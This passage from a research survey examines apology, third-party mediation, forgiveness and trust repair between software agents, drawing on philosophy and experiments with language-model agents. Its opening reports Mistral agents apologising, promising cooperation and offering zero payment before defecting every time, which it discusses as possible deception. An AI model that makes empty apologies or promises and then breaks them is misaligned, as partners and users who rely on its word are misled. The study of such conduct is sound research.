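An agent that cooperated while its partner defected has committed no offence. It has nothing to acknowledge, so its message isn't an apology by the definition used here, even if it is worded as one. Mistral still sent such messages constantly. In the 30 games without history or compensation in which it had been exploited, both copies apologised and then defected. When compensation was available, it apologised in all 30 such games, offered a payment of zero and then defected every time. Its partner cooperated in 21 of them.

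This looks like deception, but the models may have confused the game's two options, in which case some of the broken promises were misunderstandings. The game called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B". In all 30 of those games, according to an automatic classification of the messages, Mistral encouraged both players to choose Option A. Claude sometimes made the same proposal and described it as cooperation. The researchers don't claim to know which explanation is right.

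Victims sometimes apologize, so a system that treats every apology as an admission of fault would sometimes record the victim as the offender. The system should check who did what before it counts an apology as an admission.

### A conciliatory move without words

An offender can also show that it wants to cooperate by its next move alone. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, examined this in April 2026 with agents based on Gemini Pro. Two agents repeatedly choose quantities, and an agent that chooses $x$ earns

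$$x\,(15 - X),$$

where $X$ is the sum of both quantities. If each agent looks only to its own profit in the current round, both end up choosing 5 and earning 25. If both choose 3.75, they earn about 28.1 each. Over the first five rounds, the agents moved from 5 to 3.75 without exchanging messages.

The researchers then raised the second agent's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable response to 3.75. The first agent retaliated by choosing 5. Next, the researchers cut the second agent's quantity to 2.5, which they call an apology, and the first agent returned to 3.75.

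The cut to 2.5 goes well beyond a return to cooperation. If the first agent is still choosing 5, choosing 2.5 rather than 5 lowers the second agent's earnings from 25 to 18.75 and raises the first agent's from 25 to 37.5. The offender therefore gives up earnings and compensates the victim without an explanation. This works in the game because both agents know the formula for profit and can see what the other's move means. An evening delivery after a complaint would be similarly clear, but B could not tell from a cheaper morning delivery whether A had understood.

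Yao, Chen and Zhang describe only one such episode and do not say how often they repeated it. They also did not test a simple return to 3.75, so the extra sacrifice may have been unnecessary. In a related game, their prompt told the agents to match cooperative moves and punish exploitation. If the prompt for this game did the same, the first agent may just have been following instructions.

### Whether a machine can apologise

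Some philosophers would deny that any of these machines apologised. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots based on language models can produce only "rote" apologies, like the recorded message a bank plays to callers on hold. They compare these with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, in which the offender accepts blame, identifies the moral principle they violated, feels sorrow or guilt and commits to reform. Chatbots' apologies fall far short of this standard, but so do many human ones, so Magnus and colleagues need further arguments to show that chatbots can't apologise at all.

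Apologising is a speech act that requires the speaker to have attitudes about itself. Magnus and colleagues doubt that chatbots have beliefs of any kind. Even if they do, copying first-person sentences from other people would not give them beliefs about themselves, just as hearing somebody say "I am angry" doesn't make you conclude that you are angry.

An apology repairs a relationship between parties who recognise each other as morally responsible. The offender must be able to make plans and keep commitments. Many chatbots forget a conversation once it ends, and even if one does better next time, it isn't because of a decision it expressed in the apology. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not they did anything wrong.

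Magnus and colleagues consider whether we could at least pretend that chatbots apologise, but they think this would lead only to more fiction about the chatbot. They consider the idea because some philosophers defend a similar pretence about chatbots' assertions. Treating a chatbot's output as testimony can be useful, since it may lead you to facts about the world, just as a friend can direct you to a star by pointing out Orion's belt, though neither of you believes in a hunter in the sky.

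They allow, however, that a more capable system might apologise more profusely for more serious mistakes, refuse to apologise when it had made none, and credibly signal that it would avoid similar errors. Its output would then carry information about the world, though they think it still wouldn't be taking responsibility or feeling remorse.

Defenders of apology between software agents can build on this exception. B needs to know what A believed, what A now believes and what A will do at the next delivery. These are facts that B can check, and B doesn't need A to feel remorse. An apology is good enough for this purpose if it is informative and A then changes its conduct.

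On this view, the objection that chatbots apologise to everyone who complains can be tested by measuring how often an agent apologises when it was at fault and when it was not. If the two rates are equal, its apologies give no information about fault. By that standard, Mistral's apologies in the games without history did not indicate which agent had exploited the other. In the games with history, Gemini was 97 percentage points more likely to apologise after exploiting its partner than after being exploited. The partner already knew who had defected, but apologies this reliable would be useful when fault was harder to see.

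Magnus and colleagues could reply that this is just an error report with the word "sorry" in it. An error report would be enough for many purposes, but an apology also accepts that B had a complaint and gives B a commitment to rely on. If A promises evening deliveries and then comes in the morning, it has also broken its word.

Their concern about users is harder to dismiss when the message reaches a person. If A apologizes to the customer who ordered the parcel, the customer may think A feels sorry. A plain account of the mistake and the new delivery time would avoid that risk and be just as informative.

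The argument about commitment also suggests that, in practice, A's promise should cause its later behaviour, a link that Magnus and colleagues find missing in chatbots. If making the promise changed the delivery record that A's route planner reads, A's evening deliveries would result from its promise.

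## What a third-party counsellor does

An offender and its victim can sometimes settle an offence on their own. In the delivery example, B tells A which hour it prefers, A apologises and explains what it had believed, and the next parcel comes in the evening. But B may have no way of reaching A, or no reason to believe A's account of what it knew. A third agent, C, has known B's type from the start and could help with both problems.

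There is no standard definition of a counsellor between artificial agents, so the one below is new. A counsellor for A and B is a third agent that

- knows something about the offence that A or B does not,
- can send messages to both and propose what they might do next, and
- cannot impose a ruling, a penalty or a public rating on either of them.

Its work divides into separate tasks, which require different knowledge:

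| What C does | What C must know | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tells A what B prefers | B's type | A can come at the right hour, and has no excuse if it doesn't |
| Tells B that A did not know | What A knew when it set out | B has grounds to excuse A, at least in part |
| Proposes a remedy | What A and B could each do, and how they would rank the results | A and B may find an arrangement that neither had thought of |

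If C tells only A, the next parcel comes at the right hour, but B still holds the earlier delivery against A. If C tells only B, B thinks better of A, but the next parcel still comes in the morning.

Let $p$ be "B is an evening type". C can tell A what B prefers if C knows $p$ ($K_C\,p$), and can tell B that A was ignorant if C knows that A doesn't know $p$ ($K_C\neg K_A\,p$). C can know either of these things without knowing the other.

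Unlike several more familiar third parties, C has no power. A judge may need the same information as C but uses it to reach a verdict that A and B have to accept. A punisher makes A worse off. A reputation system collects ratings of A and shows them to anyone who might deal with A. Punishers and reputation systems can work from outcomes alone, but C is useful only if it knows about preferences, beliefs or options.

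### What C's report does to B's trust

Suppose B trusts A to be considerate with probability 0.70, and that A could have learned B's preferred hour only from B or from C. B knows that it never told A. C may have done, so B thinks it equally likely that A knew and that A did not. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a considerate A that knew would certainly have come in the evening, and that a selfish A always comes in the morning. Before the delivery, B's probabilities are:

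| | A does not know B's type | A knows B's type |
|---|---|---|
| A is considerate | 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35 (morning) | 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35 (evening) |
| A is selfish | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 (morning) | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 (morning) |

The parcel comes in the morning, which rules out a considerate A that knew. B's trust falls to

$$\frac{0.35}{0.35 + 0.15 + 0.15} = \frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.54.$$

C now reports that it never told A. If C is fully reliable, this also rules out the possibility that A was selfish and knew, and B's trust returns to 0.35/0.50 = 0.70.

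A less reliable C might say that A did not know even when it did. If C does this with probability $r$, and always reports real ignorance correctly, B's trust after the report is

$$\frac{0.35}{0.50 + 0.15\,r}.$$

For $r = 0.4$ this is 0.35/0.56, about 0.63. For $r = 1$ it is 0.54 again, because C would have said the same thing whatever had happened. If B allows for accidents, as it did when it used the next delivery as a test, trust falls only to 0.58 after the delivery, and C's report raises it to 0.64 when $r = 0.4$. A fully reliable report still restores it to 0.70.

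A reliable C might instead report that A knew, which would reduce B's trust in A to zero. B should not expect its trust to rise on average, just as it should not when it messages A itself.

### The duty to warn

When C tells B that A did not know, C also admits that it never told A, so B may ask whether C shares the blame.

Naumov and Tao (2020), in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, extend the logic of blame to this situation. They define a group $G$ as blameable for not warning a group $H$, written $\mathrm{Bl}_G^H\,\varphi$, if something bad happened and $G$ knew how $H$ could have prevented it. The formal conditions are those for ordinary blame, except that the preventing action $s$ is $H$'s, while $G$ must still know that it would work.

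Their example is the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff, whom Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, killed at her parents' house in October 1969. Less than two months earlier, Poddar had told Lawrence Moore, a psychiatrist at the university's clinic, that he meant to buy a gun and murder her. Moore reported this to the campus police. Tarasoff's parents could have protected her temporarily by taking her on a long holiday, but they didn't know when an attack was likely.

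In the formal version, Poddar's depression peaks in either October or November, and the parents can take their daughter away in only one of those months. The parents do not know which month it will be, and no single choice would save her in both cases, so they are not blameable. The university knows that a holiday in October would save her, so it is blameable for not warning them.

The parents sued the university. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once he determines, or by the standards of his profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, he may have to warn the victim, notify the police or take other steps. The words "should determine" make the legal duty wider than the logical one, which depends only on what the university actually knew.

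In the delivery example, let $\varphi$ again be "B gets the hour it likes less". C knew that an evening delivery would prevent this, so $\mathrm{Bl}_C^A\,\varphi$ holds even though A is not blameable. Only what C knew beforehand counts. If C learned B's type from B's complaint, C is not to blame for that delivery, but it would be to blame for keeping quiet before the next delivery.

The definition is too broad to settle when a silent counsellor deserves blame. C can count as having failed to warn A even if C could not have reached A or A already had the information. For example, if a selfish A had known B's type and come in the morning anyway, C would still count as having failed to warn it. B would too, because it also knew how A could have prevented the outcome.

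A better test would also check whether C had reason to think that A did not know, whether C could have told A in time, and whether A would have acted on the message. These are matters of degree, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame can take into account. Suppose C trusted A at 0.70 and knew that A was ignorant. Using the earlier figures for B's own message, a warning would have raised the probability of an evening delivery from 0 to 0.725. If sending it had a cost of 0.1 to C, and $N = 10$ as before, C's degree of blame is 0.725 × 0.99, or about 0.72. If C instead thought there was only a one in ten chance that A had not already heard, its degree of blame is about 0.07.

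B would get the same figure as C if it had the same beliefs and could have sent the same message. C may still differ because of its role. The court based the therapist's duty partly on the standards of his profession, and an agent that has undertaken to warn couriers similarly owes B something that a passing stranger does not.

A system can also leave nobody to blame. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) studies responsibility for the fact that no one is accountable. In one example, nobody reviews a conference paper because the committee's chair never assigned a reviewer. No reviewer is accountable, but the chair is responsible for that gap. If the chair falls ill and nobody has arranged a replacement, no one is responsible for the gap either. For the same reason, a delivery service that relies on counsellors needs a substitute for C.

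Once C warns A, A can no longer plead ignorance. In an example from *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), a governor is responsible for leaving a prisoner called Beach in prison. A board could have prevented that responsibility by denying Beach's petition, so the board is responsible for the governor's responsibility. Similarly, C makes A answerable for the next morning delivery by telling it the right hour. A counsellor that cared only about A's record might therefore keep A ignorant, which is a reason to hold C to its own duty to warn.

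### Designs for advice and mediation

Vasalou and Pitt intended their model of forgiveness for something close to a counsellor. In the online learning community they had in mind, every student, professor and administrator would have a personal "moral agent", a program that carries messages to and from other members' agents. It would also convey signs of emotion that text tends to lose, such as embarrassment, because people forgive a visibly embarrassed offender more readily. After an offence, the victim's agent would advise its owner on whether to forgive, and the owner would decide.

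In one example, Nick's agent delivers poor work to Lidia's agent, and Lidia reports the violation. Her agent points out that she has benefited from working with Nick and that this is his first offence. It also reminds her that she did something similar a few months ago. Lidia gives Nick another chance.

Lidia's agent bases its advice on her own history, so the advice would add little for a software agent with a complete log. Lidia's agent does not find out why the work was poor or tell Nick what she had wanted. If Nick's agent could pass his reasons to hers, and hers could pass back what she had expected, the two agents would come much closer to doing C's job.

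Vasalou and Pitt warn that forgiveness in their design may encourage bad conduct by removing a deserved punishment, and that members may learn to manipulate the system. An agent may also push its owner to respond too harshly by laying out all the facts of a severe offence, since people are already less inhibited online. The design presented was only preliminary, so these risks remain untested.

Other designs let the third party contribute something that neither side has. *Dispute Resolution Using Argumentation-Based Mediation* (Trescak, Sierra and colleagues, 2014) describes an automated mediator for negotiations that fail because the agents lack knowledge or resources. In its example, one agent wants to hang a picture and has a hammer and a screw. Another wants to hang a mirror and has a nail. Each believes that it needs both a hammer and a nail, so neither will give up the one it has. The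 mediator has a screwdriver and knows that a mirror can be hung with a screw and a screwdriver. The mirror agent can therefore use the mediator's screwdriver and the picture agent's screw, and give its nail to the picture agent.

The mediator looks for such solutions in rounds:

1. Each agent privately gives the mediator information or offers it resources, perhaps starting with those it values least.
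2. The mediator adds the information to its own beliefs, removes any contradictions and tries to construct a solution.
3. If it finds one, it proposes it to both agents. If both accept, the mediation has succeeded.
4. If only one agent rejects the proposal, the two negotiate over a modified version. If both reject it, or their negotiation fails, the mediator records their reasons and begins another round.

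The mediation fails when the mediator has no solution and neither agent has anything new to tell it. Each proposal is an argument, which the paper defines as a conclusion and a minimal, consistent set of statements that implies it. An agent that rejects a proposal can therefore attack a particular statement, which gives the mediator information it can use in the next round.

At the end, the mirror agent still wants to hang its mirror, and only its beliefs about how to do so have changed. Trescak and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier systems, including Family_Winner, which tries to change the parties' initial preferences until they can agree. C could use that method to stop B's complaints by persuading B to like mornings, but B would have good reason to suspect that C was working for A.

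A better proposal would leave B's preferences unchanged. Suppose C knows of a parcel locker near B's door. A leaves the parcel there in the morning and gets 1. B collects it in the evening and gets 1.8 instead of 2 because of the walk. If A also transfers 0.5 to B, A ends up with 0.5 and B with 2.3, whereas an evening delivery would give them 0 and 2.

The picture and mirror examples involve no offence, so this mediator never has to establish who knew what. A full counsellor would have to combine the mediator's search for remedies with C's reports about A's knowledge.

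### Restorative conferences in online games

Human facilitators already do similar work after real offences. Restorative justice tries to repair harm instead of punishing whoever caused it. In one of its common practices, the victim–offender conference, a facilitator helps both people discuss what happened, whom it affected and what would repair the harm. The facilitator first meets each person alone, then brings them together only if both agree and the facilitator thinks further harm is unlikely. The facilitator doesn't decide the outcome.

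Xiao, Jhaver and Salehi (2023), in *Addressing Interpersonal Harm in Online Gaming Communities*, asked whether this could work among players of Overwatch, a team-based shooting game. They interviewed 23 victims, offenders and moderators, some of whom had been in more than one of these roles, and two facilitators from a restorative justice centre. The players described a real incident and then considered a conference about it. The researchers held no conferences, so the study is evidence about attitudes and not about results.

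Many victims were willing to take part if the offender sincerely wanted to repair the harm. Some wanted to understand why the offender had done it, and others wanted an apology or a promise to change. None said they wanted the conference to lead to punishment. Other victims preferred to move on, or thought that a single meeting could do nothing about prejudice against women or transgender people.

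Offenders were less interested. Six of the participants said that they had harmed others, and only one of them wanted a conference in order to repair a relationship. He was organising a tournament with his victim and would have settled for the two of them being civil. The others had various reasons for declining or for wanting a different kind of meeting:

- A player who had attacked a woman with sexist comments when he was 16 said that he would have found the process boring and would not have gone in with an open mind.
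- Another expected a ban whether or not he talked, so he saw no point in talking.
- Some thought that the victim was also at fault and wanted to use the meeting to prove it.

Bans had little force either, because many players could simply log in with another account.

The player who was 16 at the time later stopped insulting people, after a friend advised him to spend more time with others face to face. He told the interviewers that he would probably never have made fun of other players if he had known how they felt. Knowing this might have changed his behaviour, but he would have turned down the meeting where he could have learned it.

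Software agents don't get bored, but the other reasons could apply to them. If A expects the same penalty whatever C reports, it gains nothing by letting C examine its logs. B can give A a reason to cooperate by making the penalty depend on what A knew. That won't work if A can escape every penalty by returning under a new name.

The interviews also support keeping C's role separate from the judge's. Moderators often talked to both sides after an incident, but to establish the facts and choose a punishment. One moderator with a background in restorative justice tried to hold a preparatory meeting with a player he had banned for cheating. The player offered him professional coaching, hoping to get the ban lifted. The moderator concluded that people won't speak honestly to a facilitator who has power over them. Other moderators were reluctant to give up that power because they feared victims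 would use the process against people they disliked.

Xiao and colleagues recruited from a single gaming community, partly through participants' friends, and most of the harm was harassment. An ignorant courier may be far more willing to talk than a harasser, since the facts are in its favour. For offline programmes, Xiao and colleagues cite a review that found fewer repeat offences and more satisfied victims. But those programmes are voluntary, so they may attract the people most likely to benefit.

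### Bias and confidentiality

C may favour one side. If A's operator pays C, C might be too ready to report that A was ignorant, as the C with $r = 0.4$ was. If C fears blame for its silence, it has the opposite incentive, to claim that it told A when it did not. Suppose it does this in one in five cases in which A was ignorant, and never invents ignorance. When it says that A knew, B's trust falls to 0.07/0.25 = 0.28 instead of zero. When it says that A did not know, B can believe it completely, because the report goes against C's interest.

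B can also ask another counsellor. If two counsellors with $r = 0.4$ independently report that A did not know, B's trust rises to 0.35/0.524, or about 0.67. If both are repeating what A told them, the second report gives B no further evidence.

C's knowledge can put it in a difficult position even if C is unbiased. B may have told C in confidence that it works nights. C can often avoid disclosing this by passing on only the hour. If B wants even the hour kept secret, C could tell A to ask B, though A might guess the answer from the advice. C can prevent this by giving every courier the same advice about every customer.

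As another safeguard, the picture-and-mirror mediator doesn't share one agent's private knowledge with the other, and after the case it keeps only general facts, such as how to hang a mirror, not who owned the nail. C could similarly remember that night workers tend to prefer evening deliveries and delete B's type. But then C couldn't warn B's next courier, so B should have a say in what C keeps.

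When an offender wants to stay anonymous, a third party can tell the victim that the offender is sincerely sorry, or pass on an apology, as Scarre notes in *Forgiveness and Identification* (2016). He thinks victims can forgive some offenders without knowing who they are, although anonymity may cast doubt on an offender's good faith and limits how far victim and offender can rebuild trust. B also couldn't tell whether an anonymous courier had improved, because it couldn't identify that courier's next delivery.

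### Mistakes and dependence

A counsellor that is wrong about B can cause a new offence. A starts with a probability of 0.9 that B is a morning type, and a considerate A changes its hour only if this falls below 5/8. Suppose C identifies either type correctly with probability $c$. Its report that B is an evening type should change A's hour only if

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-c)}{0.9\,(1-c) + 0.1\,c} < \frac58,$$

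which requires $c$ to be above 27/32, or about 0.84. Trescak and colleagues instead give their agents a rule to accept whatever the mediator tells them, which is safe only because they assume a trustworthy mediator. If C were right 80 per cent of the time, an A that followed this rule would be wrong in about seven out of ten cases in which C told it to come in the evening. B could catch such errors early if C sent it a copy of every message about its preferences.

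C may also be wrong about who committed the offence. In Scarre's example, some boys are playing football in the street and one of them breaks your window. You forgive the boy who did it, whoever he is. A short-sighted neighbour then tells you it was Craig, when it was Jerry. Scarre says you have forgiven Jerry, because you forgave "the boy who broke my window". The case is harder if you thought from the start that you saw Craig and forgave him by name. Scarre would then say you had forgiven Jerry by proxy, but only if it made no difference to you which boy it was.

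B can avoid the problem by attaching its forgiveness to the delivery rather than to a courier's name. If C names the wrong courier, B's record still refers to whichever courier made that delivery. But B has to attach trust to a particular agent, so C's mistake would change B's trust in the wrong courier.

A reliable counsellor also creates a risk that A will stop checking for itself. Suppose C normally warns A about 95 per cent of evening types, and A hears nothing about B. A's probability that B is an evening type falls from 0.1 to 0.005/0.905, or about 0.006. A would then gain only about 0.03 by asking B, less than the 0.1 it loses by sending the message, so A reasonably doesn't ask. But if C has crashed, its silence isn't evidence about B, and the probability should still be 0.1. C can guard against this by sending a message about every customer, so that A treats silence as a fault. It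 can also put A and B in direct contact, after which they may not need C.

### Whether C may forgive A

C can help B to forgive A, but many philosophers would deny that C can do the forgiving. Kahn, in *Third-Party Forgiveness*, imagines saying over dinner in Texas that he forgives the terrorists who killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. He argues that this would not be forgiveness, because he lacks the standing to forgive, just as he lacks the authority to marry two people by pronouncing them married. On his view, someone has standing to forgive an act only if it wronged them or they are a proxy for a person it wronged.

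He does not require an act to have done harm for it to be forgiven. If a student promises to discuss a bad grade with Kahn and doesn't appear, she spares him an unpleasant conversation, but she has still broken a promise and he can forgive her for it. This conflicts with the definition of offence used for A and B, under which an agent has no complaint unless it is worse off. A designer who wants broken promises to count as offences even when they do no harm would have to add them separately.

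Kahn allows proxies to forgive only in narrow cases. If an attack leaves a woman partly paralysed, her parents can forgive the attackers for what the parents themselves suffer, but not for violating her rights. If the attack kills her, the right to forgive passes to those closest to her. Kahn calls this right "semi-transferable" because nobody could sell it or give it to a stranger.

Some philosophers, including Neblett and Pettigrove, defend third-party forgiveness. Kahn asks whether we could replace forgiveness with "shmorgiveness", an invented practice that is the same except that anyone can do it. He admits that it might bring many of the same benefits, but he thinks it would hide the importance of the relationship between the wrongdoer and the victim, which normally can't be repaired without the victim's help.

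Software agents can use both practices. If C stopped dealing with A after hearing B's complaint, C can start again without asking anyone. But C cannot decide for B that A may choose B's delivery hour again.

Scarre describes a kind of help that respects this limit. A counsellor plays the part of the offender until the victim comes to see the offender differently and finds that she can forgive. She forgives the offender directly, not the counsellor, who she knows did nothing wrong. Scarre calls the counsellor a facilitator, not a proxy. C could do something similar by running a copy of A's decision for B, including A's belief of 0.9, so that B can see how a considerate courier came to arrive in the morning.

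Delegation is less clear. B might instruct C to let a courier choose its hour again whenever the courier didn't know the right hour and has since learned it. B made that rule, so it seems that B forgives the courier and C only carries out the decision. If B told C to use its own judgement, C would be making a choice that, on Kahn's view, belongs to B for as long as B can make it. If B's operator shut B down for good, the natural proxy would be the agent that took over B's records and deliveries, and C would have no better claim to that role than any other outsider.

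## Reconciliation: whether trust and cooperation return

Forgiveness concerns only B's response to the offence, while reconciliation depends on what both agents do afterwards. B may forgive A and still give its next parcel to another courier, or keep using A without forgiving it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reconciliation* (2015), the word can mean either a process or its outcome, an improvement in relations between parties who were at odds. We use it for the outcome, and call two agents reconciled when both have returned to cooperation after an offence. In the delivery example, B cooperates by letting A choose the hour, and A cooperates by coming at the hour that suits B. If B lets A choose again and A still comes in the morning, they are not reconciled, because B is only putting up with the offence. Critics of political reconciliation similarly worry that settler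 governments calling on indigenous peoples to reconcile may simply be asking them to accept the status quo.

### Reconciliation with and without forgiveness

All four combinations are possible:

| | A and B cooperate again | A and B do not cooperate again |
|---|---|---|
| B has forgiven A | B lets A choose the hour, and A comes in the evening | B drops the penalty, but A has stopped delivering in B's area |
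| B has not forgiven A | B still holds the offence against A, but A's route planner now has to follow a record of B's hours, so B lets it deliver | B refuses A's parcels |

B can cooperate with A without forgiving it, because B can be confident about A's next delivery while still blaming A for an earlier one. Reconciliation also happens without forgiveness when there is nothing to forgive. For example, if A could not have found out B's type, B can excuse A, and the two can continue cooperating once A knows the right hour.

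Forgiveness does not guarantee reconciliation. In *Forgiveness and the Repairing of Epistemic Trust*, Green (2021) describes forgiving as a commitment, which may be conditional, to move from blaming the wrongdoer to being open to repairing the relationship. He adds that victims should not resume their former relationship with every wrongdoer.

On some philosophical accounts, two parties are reconciled only if they get on better because they have dealt with the past. The definition used here doesn't require this, so it allows agents to reconcile by forgetting. Cambodia's prime minister recommended something similar in 1999, when he told his fellow citizens "to dig a hole and bury the past". Forgetting would work badly for A and B. If both lost their records, B would have no complaint, but A would again think that B was probably a morning type, and A would come in the morning. B can safely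 delete its record of the offence, but A has to keep its record of when to come.

Reconciliation also comes in degrees and is relative to a particular relationship. After a dispute at work, two people may reconcile as colleagues but not as friends. Similarly, B could accept parcels from A only at a fixed hour, let A choose the hour but inspect its plan first, or let A choose without inspection. Whether A and B are reconciled depends on which of these arrangements one has in mind.

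### Trusting what the offender says

In one of Green's examples, Madeleine has an affair, ends it and confesses to her husband, Martin. His commitment to the marriage settles most of his day-to-day choices, and they live together as before. But he second-guesses what she tells him about where she has been and what she has bought, and no longer trusts her as a source of information. Green calls this kind of trust epistemic, and points out that it requires confidence in a person's sincerity and goodwill as well as their competence.

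B should therefore keep separate estimates of how A behaves and how truthful A is. A morning delivery made in ignorance of B's type gives B no reason to think that A lies. But if A knew the type and claims it didn't, B has reason to doubt A's later excuses, promises and acknowledgements too. B relies on an acknowledgement to establish that A has learned the right hour, so such a lie could make the relationship harder to repair than the delivery did.

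Green also describes people who forgive an act but not the person. They give up demands for compensation and never mention the episode again, but they permanently lower their opinion of the offender's character, which affects their later dealings. Green thinks this falls short of forgiveness. B would do the equivalent if it cancelled the penalty but left A's trust score at its lowest point. If A knew B's type, the offence was real evidence about A, and B may keep the lower score until it sees better conduct. If B lowered the score because it wrongly assumed that A knew, it should correct the score.

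Green thinks a repaired relationship can be stronger than the original because each party has seen how the other deals with a wrong. The delivery example supports this view, since B's trust in A rose from 0.70 to about 0.92 when A came in the evening after B's message.

### Ways of measuring reconciliation

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they measure behaviour that should change with it. Each of the common measures can give the wrong impression:

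| Measure | What would suggest reconciliation | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the partner again | B gives A its next parcel | B may have no other courier |
| Checking its work less | B inspects A's route plan less often | Inspection may have become more expensive, or B may depend on A for less |
| Regaining the earlier payoff | B does as well as before the offence | B may owe its recovery to other couriers |
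| Time taken | B returns to A after a few deliveries | Victims that never return have no time to report, and a quick return may be rash |

These measures cover only the victim's behaviour. Agent A might also have withdrawn, for example by avoiding a customer that penalised it for an honest mistake. A full test would have to measure both agents' behaviour.

### Trust after offences between people online

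An early experiment on this question involved people rather than software agents. Vasalou, Hopfensitz and Pitt (2008), in *In praise of forgiveness*, studied victims of online offenders who had acted unintentionally or out of character. They compared three systems:

- a reputation system,
- a reputation system with a forum that could show the victim an apology from the offender, and
- a system with both of these and a "forgiveness" component, which gave the victim information showing that the offender was trustworthy in the system's judgement.

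The second and third systems helped victims recover their trust, but at different times. An apology restored trust only if the offender cooperated in a later interaction. The forgiveness component restored trust immediately after the offence, and trust also returned in the later interaction.

The delay after an apology makes sense if victims treat the apology as a claim and test it in the next interaction. The forgiveness component differs because it supplies evidence from somebody other than the offender. However, Vasalou and colleagues were interested in offenders who deserved a fair hearing. A system that can restore trust in them immediately might also restore trust in an offender it has misjudged.

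### How AI agents check a partner that has failed

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how often language models pay to check a teammate's work. Four agents must escape a room by assembling a password from the answers to four arithmetic puzzles. Three of them run on the model being tested, and the fourth follows a script that determines when its answer is wrong. Each agent sees only its own puzzle and, for each of the other puzzles, the names of the agents that endorse an answer.

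Every agent starts with four coins. In each round it can do nothing, pay a coin to see another puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all the survivors, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins, so an agent wastes coins by checking a reliable partner but can die by trusting an unreliable one.

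Some models are more cautious than others by nature, so Chen compared each with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game in the games where the scripted partner was right:

| | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
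| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four larger models learned to check a reliable team about 60 to 85 per cent less. When the partner failed once at the start, Opus and GPT-5.1 showed less of this trust, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed none of it, and Sonnet checked no more than if the partner had never failed. When the partner was right for three games and then wrong in the next two, Sonnet's checks rose to 2.87 per game and Opus's to 2.51.

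#### Whether suspicion fell on the right agent

Chen also recorded what share of the checks went to the scripted partner's puzzle.

| | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.1% | 14.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.6% | 24.0% | 24.7% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly concentrated their checks on the partner that had failed. Chen concludes that Opus and Sonnet instead became more cautious towards the whole team, because the share of their checks that went to that partner was almost the same as without memory. But after one failure, Opus checked that partner about three times as often as it checked one that never failed (roughly 0.5 times a game instead of 0.16), while its checks on the others rose by only about a third. Sonnet hardly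 changed how often it checked either that partner or the others after a single failure.

If suspicion spreads to innocent teammates, measuring only the relation between A and B would miss that harm. Green describes the same thing in people, when someone betrayed in one relationship expects betrayal in the next.

#### How far trust recovered

Most models gradually checked less as the partner kept giving correct answers, but within eleven games their checking generally did not fall to the level seen with a partner that had never failed. The timing of the failures mattered more than their number. After failures in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57.3 per cent of its checks at the partner that had failed, and Opus 52.7 per cent. When the two failures came in games one and five, the shares were 23.7 and 36.8 per cent. The total number of checks hardly differed between the two schedules, so counting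 checks alone would not have revealed the effect.

Reacting strongly to two failures in a row is reasonable, because they may have a lasting cause, but the nine correct games that followed should have indicated that the cause had gone. Chen suggests that the models carry a condensed account of earlier games into each new one, and that two adjacent failures are more easily reduced to "this partner is unreliable" than two scattered ones.

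Opus checked a partner less if it had failed after a period of good conduct than if it had failed at the start, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked it more. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39 per cent of its checks at a partner that had failed in games four and five, compared with 55 per cent at one that had failed in games one and two. The share for GPT-5.1 was 92 per cent after the later failures and 82 per cent after the earlier ones, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 43 and 21 per cent.

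Checking more did not make the agents safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and earned the fewest coins in every version of the game. In the versions with failures, 99 per cent of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1 earned the most in every version, with 3.80 coins per game when the partner was reliable and 2.60 when it failed three times. However, these scores are a poor measure of recovery, because a wrong answer can lower them directly, regardless of its effect on trust.

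The results come from only five runs per model with a reliable partner and ten with each pattern of failures. The partner couldn't apologise, explain itself or learn from a complaint, so only its later answers could restore trust.

### A simulated betrayal and repair

In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026), the victim chooses among partners, so we can see whether it goes back to the one that betrayed it. The agent uses active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent infers the hidden causes of what it observes and plans actions based on those beliefs and its preferences. In each round it has 10 points, picks one of four partners and invests an amount $a$ between 0 and 5. It ends the round with $10 + 0.5a$ if the partner cooperates and $10 - a$ if the partner defects. Investing therefore raises its expected points for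 that round only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

The "affect" in the model is a measure of confidence, and has nothing to do with pleasure or anger. Suppose the agent gave probability $p$ to what the partner then did. The evidence for its confidence in its model of that partner changes by

$$\phi = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{0.5},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the agent reacts. An action that the agent expected with probability 0.95 contributes $0.64\alpha$, and one that it gave only 0.05 contributes $-2.30\alpha$. Higher confidence makes the agent commit more firmly to the plan that looks best. It doesn't make the agent like the partner, since a partner that defects every time is perfectly predictable and therefore also raises confidence.

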